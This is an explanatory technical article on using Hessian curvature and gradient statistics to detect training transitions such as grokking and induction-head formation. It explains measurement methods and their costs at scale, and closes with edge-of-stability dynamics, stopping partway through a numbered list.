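# Hessian curvature and gradient statistics as signatures of training transitions

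## What are curvature and gradient statistics, and what counts as a training transition?

Curvature and gradient statistics are measurements of a neural network taken during training. A network has many parameters, which are adjustable numbers that it uses to compute its output. Training changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answers are. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current parameters, and curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the parameters change.

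Networks can improve unevenly. Some memorize their training examples and begin to generalize only much later, and others form a new internal mechanism within a short stretch of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, treats this as a safety problem because if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests on an intermediate version of a model offer limited assurance about the final one. A change in slope or curvature that reliably accompanied or preceded such events could be used to detect them, even if nobody knew beforehand what the network would learn.

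### Loss, gradients and the Hessian

Write w for the list of parameters and ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on training example i. The training loss L(w) is the average of the ℓᵢ(w). Every example has its own gradient gᵢ, the list of derivatives of ℓᵢ with respect to each parameter, and the gradient g of the whole loss is the average of the gᵢ. Gradient descent repeats the step

w ← w − ηg,

where the learning rate η sets the size of the move. Averaging over the whole dataset (full-batch training) is expensive, so most training runs average over a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples whose gradient estimates the full one with some error. Many runs add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small factor at each step.

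A model with two parameters and two training examples can illustrate the main quantities. Suppose the example losses are ℓ₁ = 20w₁² and ℓ₂ = w₂², so their mean is L = 10w₁² + ½w₂². At the point (1, 1), the per-example gradients are (40, 0) and (0, 2), and their mean is (20, 1). The two gradients are at right angles, so a small step down one example's gradient leaves the other example's loss unchanged. Each gradient differs from the mean by 20 in one coordinate and 1 in the other, so the total variance is 20² + 1² = 401. The squared norm (length) of the mean gradient is also 401. The gradient noise scale is the ratio of the variance to this squared norm, which is 1 here.

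The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along wᵢ changes as wⱼ moves. For the loss above, H has 20 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small step along an eigenvector of H changes the slope only in that direction, and the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Here the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is 20. The trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is 21, and the rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, is 2.

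Steep directions in real networks rarely line up with single parameters. For example, the loss 5.25w₁² + 9.5w₁w₂ + 5.25w₂² has a Hessian with 10.5 on the diagonal and 9.5 off it. Its eigenvalues are again 20 and 1, but the steep direction now runs along the line w₁ = w₂. The second derivative for either parameter alone is 10.5, which misses the curvature of 20. The full matrix captures it, but for a network with a million parameters that matrix has a trillion entries.

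At a minimum, the Hessian also can't distinguish a direction along which the loss is constant from one along which it rises more slowly than quadratically. If w₂⁴ replaces ½w₂² in the first loss, the curvature along w₂ at the minimum is zero and the rank drops to 1, just as it would if the loss did not depend on w₂. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore object to relying on the trace, the top eigenvalues or the rank. They instead track the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the allowed loss falls.

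### How the learning rate limits curvature

Take a single parameter and the loss (λ/2)w², whose curvature is λ everywhere. The gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent gives

w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

After t steps, the parameter has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^t. If ηλ is below 1, the parameter approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, 1 − ηλ is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the parameter jumps across the minimum at every step but still gets closer to it. If ηλ is above 2, each jump lands further away than the last. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if λ is below 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01.

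With more parameters, the same argument applies along each eigenvector, so the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, is the first to exceed the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic like the example above, with eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the factor in the steep direction is −0.8, and gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and ten steps from (1, 1) raise the loss from 10.5 to about 383, even though the loss along the shallow direction keeps falling.

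A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so the limit strictly applies only to the quadratic that best fits the loss near the current parameters. It still predicts the initial behavior well. Cohen and colleagues found that once the sharpness passes 2/η, the parameters start to oscillate with growing amplitude along the direction of highest curvature. Training then usually continues in a regime called the edge of stability, where the sharpness stays near the limit. A measured sharpness can therefore depend as much on the experimenter's choice of η as on what the network has learned.

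### Momentum, Adam and the preconditioned Hessian

Few large networks train with plain gradient descent. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, where β₁ is often 0.9. Oscillations partly cancel in that average, so training stays stable at higher curvature. The limit rises from 2/η to (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), or 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) writes the same limit as 2/η times a momentum factor, (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 19 here. Some software omits the (1 − β₁) in front of the gradient, which lowers the limit to (2 + 2β₁)/η, so comparing limits between papers requires checking which convention each one follows.

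Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps this average (its first moment) together with a second moment, a running average ν of each parameter's squared gradient. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of ν, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with large recent gradients thus take smaller steps relative to those gradients. Collect the divisors in a diagonal matrix P, the preconditioner. The update becomes w ← w − ηP⁻¹m, and the curvature that governs stability is that of the preconditioned Hessian

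P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2).

The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian. In the two-parameter example, suppose the gradient has stayed near (20, 1) long enough for ν to settle at (400, 1). P then has 20 and 1 on its diagonal, so both eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian equal 1, while the raw sharpness is still 20.

The limit of 38/η is exact only for a version of Adam with P frozen, running on a quadratic. In real training, P keeps changing. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested whether the frozen version still predicts when Adam becomes unstable. In full-batch training it did, across a range of learning rates and values of β₁ and β₂ (the constant that sets how quickly past gradients lose weight in ν). So the raw sharpness alone does not show how close a network trained with Adam is to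 instability.

### What counts as a transition

Researchers often call abrupt changes in training "phase transitions", a term from physics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats earlier theorists' caution that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so the term is a metaphor for a change of regime. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal representation, and adds that the two kinds of shift need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

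A narrower definition is more useful for testing whether curvature or gradients can detect such events. A transition is a comparatively fast, lasting change in what a network computes or how it learns, established by evidence other than the statistic under test. Without that independent evidence, the test would be circular, since a researcher who dates a transition by a jump in sharpness cannot then use the same jump to show that sharpness detects transitions. Requiring the change to last excludes loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the training loss from which a run usually recovers.

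Even with independent evidence, the date depends on the method. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, take the first step at which test accuracy reaches 99%. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fit straight segments to a curve and take the first bend. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the greatest acceleration of a metric f, the step t that maximizes

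[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

for a chosen interval Δ. That formula returns some step for every curve, however smooth, so it can date a break but cannot prove that one occurred. Pass-or-fail metrics such as accuracy cause a further difficulty, since they can make steady improvement look sudden. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that their breaks persisted under continuous metrics.

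### The known transitions

Grokking is delayed generalization. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) traced how a one-layer transformer groks addition modulo 113. The network first memorizes the training data, then builds a circuit that adds using sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and finally loses the memorized solution under weight decay. Test accuracy jumps only in this last phase, after the circuit has formed. Grokking therefore includes two events that can be dated, the growth of the circuit and the jump in accuracy, and a statistic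 that changes well before accuracy may simply coincide with the first. Their networks did not grok without regularization such as weight decay, but the division run of Power and colleagues grokked without any, so regularization is not always necessary.

The second test case is the formation of induction heads in language models. An attention head is a component that draws information from earlier positions in a text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and raises the probability of the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies the identity of each token into the next position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads form early in training in every language model studied with more than one layer. At that point, the training loss shows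 a bump and the models become much better at using their context, which the study measured as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. When changes to the architecture shifted the timing of the bump, the formation of induction heads and the improvement in context use shifted with it.

A sudden drop in loss can result from several gradual changes. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label images from two labelled examples. The loss plateaued while the networks guessed between the two labels, then dropped suddenly. The researchers held chosen internal activations fixed throughout training, which let them trace the drop to three subcircuits that each developed gradually.

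In-context linear regression is a synthetic task in which each sequence contains input-output pairs generated by a new linear rule, which the network has to infer from the earlier pairs. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on this task. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict zero, the best answer available without the context. From 1,000 to 40,000 steps, it learned to use the context. From 40,000 to 320,000 steps, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs, while many weights in its final normalization layer fell to zero. These changes are slow compared with grokking's jump in accuracy. Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries using plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC), so only the measurements of behaviour and weights are independent evidence for the transitions.

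The last example is BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and saw its loss fall steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the fall, some attention heads abruptly specialized in linking grammatically related words. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. When the team penalized attention between related words throughout training, neither the specialization nor the improvement clearly appeared, which suggests that the model needs the specialized heads to develop the grammatical ability.

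### Four demands on a signature

A statistic may change near one of these events but have little to do with it. To count as a signature, the change should occur before or during the transition, be absent from matched runs without a transition, also appear under different optimizer settings, and provide information that the loss curve does not.

Whether a geometric signal appears before or after a transition can differ between tasks. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how strongly the movement of a network's weights concentrates in one leading direction. This concentration decreased before grokking on modular arithmetic and on a bracket-matching language, but after grokking on SCAN, a task of turning commands into actions. With results from arithmetic alone, the decrease would have looked like a general early warning. Sparse measurements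 can also hide the order. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first saved version of OLMo, an open language model, comes after 4 billion tokens of training, probably after its induction heads formed.

Matched runs are necessary because many statistics drift throughout training, so they change before a transition even if they are unrelated to it. Grokking experiments supply such controls with little extra work. Manir and Rupa trained five two-layer networks with identical settings and different random seeds. Three generalized 20,000 to 32,000 steps after memorizing, one took 210,000, and one had not generalized when training stopped at 400,000. For induction heads, using a one-layer model or a context of 16 tokens or fewer prevents the transition, but also changes the network or its data. The penalty on BERT's attention is a more targeted control. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)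 makes this kind of intervention the last step in analysing abrupt learning, after identifying the visible event, tracking hidden variables and modelling how they evolve.

Optimizer settings can produce a change in curvature that looks like a transition, or change when a real transition occurs. Halving the learning rate η from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the limit on sharpness from 200 to 400, so a run that was at the old limit can show a large rise in curvature without the model gaining any new ability. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form after about e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) updates, where B is the batch size and C is the context length in tokens, and that model size makes no significant difference. For contexts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives roughly 2,800 updates at a batch size of 16 and 780 at a batch size of 512. A genuine signature of induction heads should shift by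 the same number of updates.

Comparison with the loss matters most when the transition is already visible in the loss, as with induction heads and BERT's syntax. Recording the loss takes no extra computation, so a curvature measurement that only reproduces the bump in the loss adds computation without any benefit. Curvature measurements can add more when the change isn't visible in the loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that a smooth average loss can contain many sudden improvements on particular subsets of the data, at different times.

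In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case, in which a network must discover which few bits of a long random string determine its label. They proved that a simplified network's error stays at or above 49%, barely better than guessing, for almost all the time before it succeeds. In ordinary networks on the same task, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value grew steadily while loss and error plateaued.

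## How is curvature measured, and what does it cost on a large model?

The Hessian of a single layer in a language model is too large to store. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 17 million weights, so its Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, more than a petabyte at four bytes each. Practical methods multiply the Hessian by chosen vectors without ever forming it, and work out its eigenvalues from the results.

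### The Hessian-vector product

For a fixed vector v, g·v is the slope of the loss along v, scaled by v's length. Differentiating this single number with respect to all the parameters gives

∇(g·v) = Hv,

because H contains the derivatives of g. For the tilted loss 5.25w₁² + 9.5w₁w₂ + 5.25w₂² from the previous section, g is (10.5w₁ + 9.5w₂, 9.5w₁ + 10.5w₂). With v = (1, 0), g·v is 10.5w₁ + 9.5w₂, and its gradient is (10.5, 9.5), the first column of H.

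Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which evaluates the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through that calculation to find the derivatives. A Hessian-vector product adds another backward pass through the first one. This takes roughly as much compute as two gradient evaluations, and the result is exact for the chosen batch. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports about five seconds per product for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, using 128 images on an ordinary Apple CPU.

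### From products to eigenvalues

Power iteration is the simplest way to find the sharpness. It starts with a random unit vector v, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches v most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so v gradually turns towards it. The estimate of the eigenvalue is vᵀHv, the curvature along v. In the example above, where the true value is 20, starting from (1, 0) gives an estimate of 10.5 at first, 19.95 after one multiplication and 19.9999 after two.

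Convergence is fast here because the second eigenvalue is only 1. If it were 18, each multiplication would shrink the unwanted component by only 10% relative to the wanted one. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note that iterative solvers can need hundreds of steps and sometimes fail to converge. Power iteration also finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative.

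The Lanczos algorithm gets more out of the same products. Power iteration discards all but the latest vector, whereas Lanczos builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂ and so on. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by H, removes the parts that lie along the last two vectors, and rescales what remains:

βₖ₊₁qₖ₊₁ = Hqₖ − αₖqₖ − βₖqₖ₋₁, where αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ.

After m steps, the α and β values fill a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H. In the two-parameter example, two steps give 20 and 1 exactly. The method requires m products, or about 2m gradient evaluations, and also returns approximate eigenvectors. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) warns that these eigenvectors can become unreliable when their eigenvalues are closer together than the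 solver's tolerance, which was 10⁻³ in most of its experiments. A sudden rotation of the top eigenvector may therefore only mean that two nearly equal eigenvalues have swapped order.

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are each +1 or −1. In the example, (1, 1) gives 40 and (1, −1) gives 2, which average to the exact trace, 21. Each vector requires one Hessian-vector product. Since the square of every entry of v is 1, the diagonal of H contributes its exact sum every time, and only the off-diagonal entries add noise. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) therefore prefers these vectors to Gaussian ones for matrices that are nearly diagonal. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) reuses the same mini-batches for every model so that sampling noise doesn't look like a difference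 between models.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole distribution of H's eigenvalues. It runs m Lanczos steps from a random vector and computes the eigenvalues of the resulting m × m matrix. It weights each one by the squared first entry of its eigenvector, which estimates the fraction of H's eigenvalues near that value. Averaging over s random starts reduces the noise and takes s × m Hessian-vector products in total.

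The output is a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues, so it can show things the sharpness can't, such as the share of eigenvalues near zero. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters during training with 3-bit weights. The share of eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 rose from 7% at the start to 41% after 80,000 steps. That share depends on the cutoff, and it would also rise if every eigenvalue shrank in magnitude.

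### A cost example

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) reports 9.36 seconds per Hessian-vector product for a model with 32 billion parameters, using eight GPUs and a batch of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At that speed, a trace estimate from 10 random vectors takes about a minute and a half. Twenty Lanczos steps take about three minutes, and a full spectrum from 10 starts of 20 steps each takes 31 minutes, the equivalent of 400 gradient evaluations. In two tests, the arithmetic outside the products added less than 2% to the running time.

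Twenty Lanczos steps take as much compute as 40 gradient evaluations. If each evaluation uses as much data as a training update, measuring at every update multiplies the compute for training by about 41. Measuring every 100 updates adds 40%, and measuring every 1,000 adds 4%. Measuring every 1,000 updates could miss a transition, because induction heads can form after about 780 updates according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. A smaller measurement batch takes less compute but gives a noisier result.

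Memory can be a tighter limit than time. At two bytes per number, each Lanczos vector for this model takes 64 gigabytes, so keeping all 20 takes 1.28 terabytes. Each step uses only the last two vectors, so software can discard the older ones, but rounding errors then accumulate. New vectors stop being perpendicular to the early ones, and Lanczos produces spurious copies, known as ghosts, of eigenvalues it has already found.

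### What breaks at scale

Large models usually run attention through FlashAttention, a program that computes attention in small blocks so that it never stores the full table of interactions between tokens. It provides first derivatives but not second ones, so the second backward pass fails. Ordinary attention supports second derivatives but stores the full table, whose size grows with the square of the sequence length. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) found in *FlashBoB* that generic software ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU at 8,192 tokens, for one attention layer of the size used in GPT-2 Small. Their replacement computes exact second derivatives in two sweeps over the table, one by rows and one by columns, and carries only two numbers per row between them. It reached 262,144 tokens on the same GPU.

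Sharding, which splits a model's parameters across GPUs, causes a different failure. Standard sharding software sums gradients outside the record that automatic differentiation relies on, then deletes them, so the second backward pass has nothing to differentiate. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) avoids this by placing whole layers on separate GPUs, which preserves the record but leaves most of the GPUs idle at any moment. It also switches FlashAttention off.

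This was enough to estimate the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further, on a server with eight GPUs. Granziol puts the compute at 480 GPU-hours for 20 products. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, ten Lanczos steps gave eigenvalues from about −82,000 to 21,000, with almost all the weight near zero. The large negative values are surprising in a trained model, because they mark directions in which the loss curves downwards. Power iteration would converge on a negative eigenvalue here instead of the sharpness.

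Some of that negative curvature may come from the choice of text. When Granziol measured Pythia-12B, an open language model, on a larger sample of its own training data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared. On Wikipedia text, a larger sample reduced their magnitude but did not remove them. Comparisons between checkpoints (saved versions of a model) therefore need to use the same text. Each spectrum also comes from a single random vector. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, several ghosts appeared within 25 steps, so Granziol recommends staying below 20 and often used only 10. In a study of transitions, a ghost beside the top eigenvalue could be mistaken for a new outlier.

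### Finite differences and models above 100 billion parameters

Granziol and Juarev avoid the second backward pass. They shift the parameters by a small amount ε along v, compute the gradient, do the same in the opposite direction, and divide the difference by the distance between the two points:

Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)] / 2ε.

The method works with FlashAttention because its two gradients are ordinary ones, and with sharding because each GPU shifts its own share of the parameters. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it took 22 seconds with a batch of 80, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer with a batch of 32.

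The result is an approximation whose error depends on ε. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, which adds an error proportional to ε². If ε is too small, the two gradients are almost identical, and dividing their difference by 2ε magnifies rounding errors in proportion to 1/ε. Granziol and Juarev estimate that with 32-bit numbers, the best ε is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² and leaves errors of about 10⁻⁵. They estimate that with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the best ε is about 0.1 and leaves errors of about 10⁻².

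The usable range in practice was lower. On Pythia-160M, the outliers were clear for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix and the outliers vanished. The best ε depends on the size of the gradient and on higher derivatives of the loss, both of which change during a run. With a fixed ε, outliers could therefore seem to appear or disappear when only the measurement error had changed. Repeating the measurement with several values of ε would expose this.

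Granziol and Juarev used this method to estimate the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, and again found large negative eigenvalues. They used ten Lanczos steps on sequences of only 64 tokens and describe the plot as indicative. So few steps can locate the extremes of the spectrum but reveal little about the rest. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) argue that the 10 to 20 steps typical of large-model studies resolve the tails of the spectrum poorly. Their own, much longer runs resolved eigenvalues across six orders of magnitude, but on a 150-million-parameter model.

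### Can the Hessian be computed layer by layer?

A common way to save computation is to treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, with one block per layer, which ignores interactions between layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation by multiplying the full Hessian by a random vector and comparing each layer's part of the result with what that layer's block would give alone. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31. An estimate of zero everywhere would have a relative error of 1. For a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model after fine-tuning, the error was 1.21 and the similarity 0.004.

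If every layer interacted with all 28 layers as strongly as with itself, a random vector would produce an error of 0.98 and a similarity of 0.19, which is close to the Qwen result. The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret. A block's own contribution is part of the full product, so the similarity can be near zero only if the other layers cancel that contribution or numerical noise is much larger than both. Granziol and Juarev attribute the low similarity to strong coupling between layers.

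The approximation affects some statistics more than others. The trace depends only on the diagonal, so the traces of the blocks add up to the exact total. But the largest eigenvalue among the blocks can be well below the sharpness, just as the single-parameter curvatures are in the tilted example.

### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues replace the eigenvalue calculation with a direct test of how far the weights w can move along the optimizer's current update direction Δ before the loss L rises. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η for which L(w − ηΔ) exceeds L(w), and the critical sharpness is 2/η_c.

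Finding η_c takes only forward passes. The search begins with a guess, usually the value from the previous measurement, and doubles or halves it until the loss crosses its current level. It then bisects the resulting interval four times, which narrows the relative error to about 1/16. The search takes five or six forward passes in total. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the measurement equals about two gradient evaluations, compared with 40 for the Lanczos run above.

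On a quadratic, the loss after the step changes by −ηΔᵀg + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ. Setting this to zero shows that the critical sharpness equals ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg, which Kalra and colleagues call the directional sharpness. For plain gradient descent, Δ is the gradient itself, and the formula becomes a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues λᵢ:

Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so this value is at most the sharpness. The two are equal only when the gradient lies entirely along the steepest direction. For adaptive optimizers, the preconditioned Hessian and gradient take the place of the raw ones, although momentum makes the formula approximate.

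The weighted average can be far below the sharpness. In the first example of the previous section, L = 10w₁² + ½w₂², the eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At (1, 1), the gradient is (20, 1) and the weighted average is 19.95. At (0.01, 1), the gradient is (0.2, 1) and the average drops to 1.73, although the sharpness is still 20. A single step with η = 0.2 lowers the loss there, but every step triples the size of w₁, so repeated steps eventually diverge. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives an extreme case for Adam, in which a direction with no gradient keeps the sharpness well above the stability limit.

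Critical sharpness can therefore change when the gradient changes direction, even if the curvature stays the same. Kalra and colleagues trained small networks on the image dataset CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and found that sharpness climbed steadily, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the stability limit. Someone who tracked only critical sharpness might report a sudden transition. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually, and in a transformer with about 100 million parameters, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness throughout training. The team also measured critical sharpness on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, after rebuilding Adam's missing running averages over 100 steps with the parameters held fixed.

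*Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) estimates curvature with another step-size probe, a line search that starts with a large step and shortens it until the loss falls enough. In 56% of the measurements on CIFAR-10, the search accepted the largest step allowed, so those measurements gave no information about curvature. The accepted step was correlated with the top eigenvalue, but both drifted over training, so part of the correlation may reflect the shared trend.

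### Tracking the top eigenvector during training

Power iteration wastes many of its steps on turning a random vector towards the right direction. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, start instead from the top eigenvector found at the previous training step. They proved that the angle between successive top eigenvectors satisfies

sin(angle) ≤ (K/γ) × ‖change in parameters‖,

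where K bounds how quickly the Hessian changes and γ is the gap between its two largest eigenvalues. In a four-layer transformer small enough for an exact calculation, the angle was usually below 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Five products from this warm start gave a more accurate eigenvalue than 20 from a random one. For Adam, the method divides the vector by the square root of the preconditioner before and after each product, which yields the preconditioned sharpness.

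Ramasinghe and colleagues used five products per measurement on models of up to 3 billion parameters, but checked the accuracy only on the four-layer model. Five products per step still add about ten gradient evaluations if each product uses the full training batch. The guarantee also weakens when it would be most useful for detecting transitions. If a new direction of high curvature overtakes the old one, the gap γ shrinks to zero at the crossing and the bound no longer limits the angle. The tracker may then keep following the old direction and detect the new one late. An occasional restart from a random vector, or a Lanczos run, would guard against this.

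### Perturbing the parameters

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimate sharpness by measuring how much random noise changes a model's predictions. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 10⁻⁵ to every parameter, compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions with and without noise, and average over ten noise samples per batch. This takes only forward passes, so they could apply it to models with up to 8 billion parameters. On checkpoints of Pythia-14m, which is small enough for an eigenvalue calculation, the estimate closely followed the true sharpness through training.

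The agreement is indirect, because random noise moves the parameters in all directions at once. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, show for a related measure that the average rise in loss, divided by σ², tends to half the trace of the Hessian as the noise shrinks. They scale the noise to each weight and use a Hessian rescaled to match. With the KL divergence, the same argument gives half the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains if the network's outputs are treated as linear in its parameters. The proxy therefore measures total curvature, and it follows the sharpness only while total curvature and sharpness rise and fall together. Rofin and colleagues checked this on one small model.

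They also continued training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 steps with and without lowering the learning rate. They expected lowering it to raise the estimate, but the two curves were similar and declined slightly. They suspect the different training data or the short run was responsible.

### Choosing a measure

Small batches overestimate the sharpness on average, while their estimates of the trace are noisy but unbiased. In the first example, the two training examples have Hessians with diagonals (40, 0) and (0, 2), and the average Hessian has diagonal (20, 1). The sharpness of a single example is 40 or 2, which averages 21, above the true value of 20. The trace of a single example is also 40 or 2, but the true trace is 21, which equals the average.

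Rescaling the parameters can change curvature without changing what the network computes. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁w₂, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output and zero loss, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. The higher value correctly indicates that gradient descent needs smaller steps at the second point, but it would be misleading as evidence of a transition. Cheng and colleagues use an adaptive Hessian, which multiplies the entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ| and has a top eigenvalue of 2 at both points. When they compared how well such measures explain generalization, the size of the perturbation usually mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue.

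| Measure | Suitable use | Approximate cost | Dependence on the batch | Dependence on rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-started power iteration | Following sharpness closely during a run | 5 products (10 gradients) | Small batches overestimate it | Yes |
| Lanczos, m steps | Finding outliers at both ends of the spectrum | 2m gradients | Small batches exaggerate the extremes | Yes |
| Hutchinson's trace, s vectors | Total curvature, including layer by layer | 2s gradients | Noisy but unbiased | Yes |
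| Stochastic Lanczos quadrature | Shape of the whole spectrum at selected checkpoints | 2sm gradients | Small batches broaden the spectrum | Yes |
| Critical sharpness | Frequent checks on a large run | 5–6 forward passes | Varies with both the update and the loss | Yes |
| Perturbation proxy | Comparing checkpoints of large models | 11 forward passes per batch | Noisy; needs the same text throughout | Yes, with fixed noise |
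| Adaptive Hessian | Comparing networks whose weights differ in scale | Same as the method used to estimate it | Same as the chosen statistic | No, for rescaling between layers |

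## Why does sharpness rise and then hover at a level set by the learning rate?

Sharpness can change a great deal in training runs with no known transition. In full-batch gradient descent, it usually rises to the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues showed this pattern across many architectures and tasks in 2021, and called the rise progressive sharpening.

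### The rise and the plateau

In one experiment, a small network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of η = 2/600, which puts the stability limit on sharpness at 600. With a squared-error loss, sharpness dipped briefly and then climbed until the network classified 99% of its training images correctly, without reaching the limit. When VGG, a standard image classifier, was trained with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

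Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low probability on the correct answer, sharpness typically drops at the end of training. By then the network is so confident that small changes in its outputs barely affect the loss. The drop could be mistaken for a transition, although the network is only growing more confident in answers it already gives.

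The cause of progressive sharpening is still unclear. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that earlier studies assumed the sharpening without specifying a mechanism.

In a run with η = 0.01, where the limit is 200, the oscillation was at first too weak to affect the loss. The loss spiked about 215 steps after sharpness crossed the limit, then resumed its uneven decline. In another run, the team cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 after sharpness had settled at 200. Sharpness began to rise at once and stopped at the new limit of 300.

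A small enough learning rate keeps sharpness below the limit, but training then takes much longer. In one comparison, such a run needed 3,700 steps, while a run with a larger learning rate needed 1,000.

### Self-stabilization

On a quadratic loss, the oscillation would grow forever. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trace the difference to the third-order terms of the loss, using an argument that Damian had developed with Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee. Beneventano (2026), in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, pictures a valley that narrows as it descends. A loss with that shape is

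L = ½yx² − 2y,

where x is the position across the valley and y is the position along it. On the valley floor, at x = 0, the curvature across the valley is y. The loss falls as y grows, so moving downhill makes the valley sharper. One step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηy)x and y ← y + η(2 − ½x²).

With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and the feedback works as follows:

1. While x is close to zero, y rises by 0.2 per step. This is progressive sharpening.
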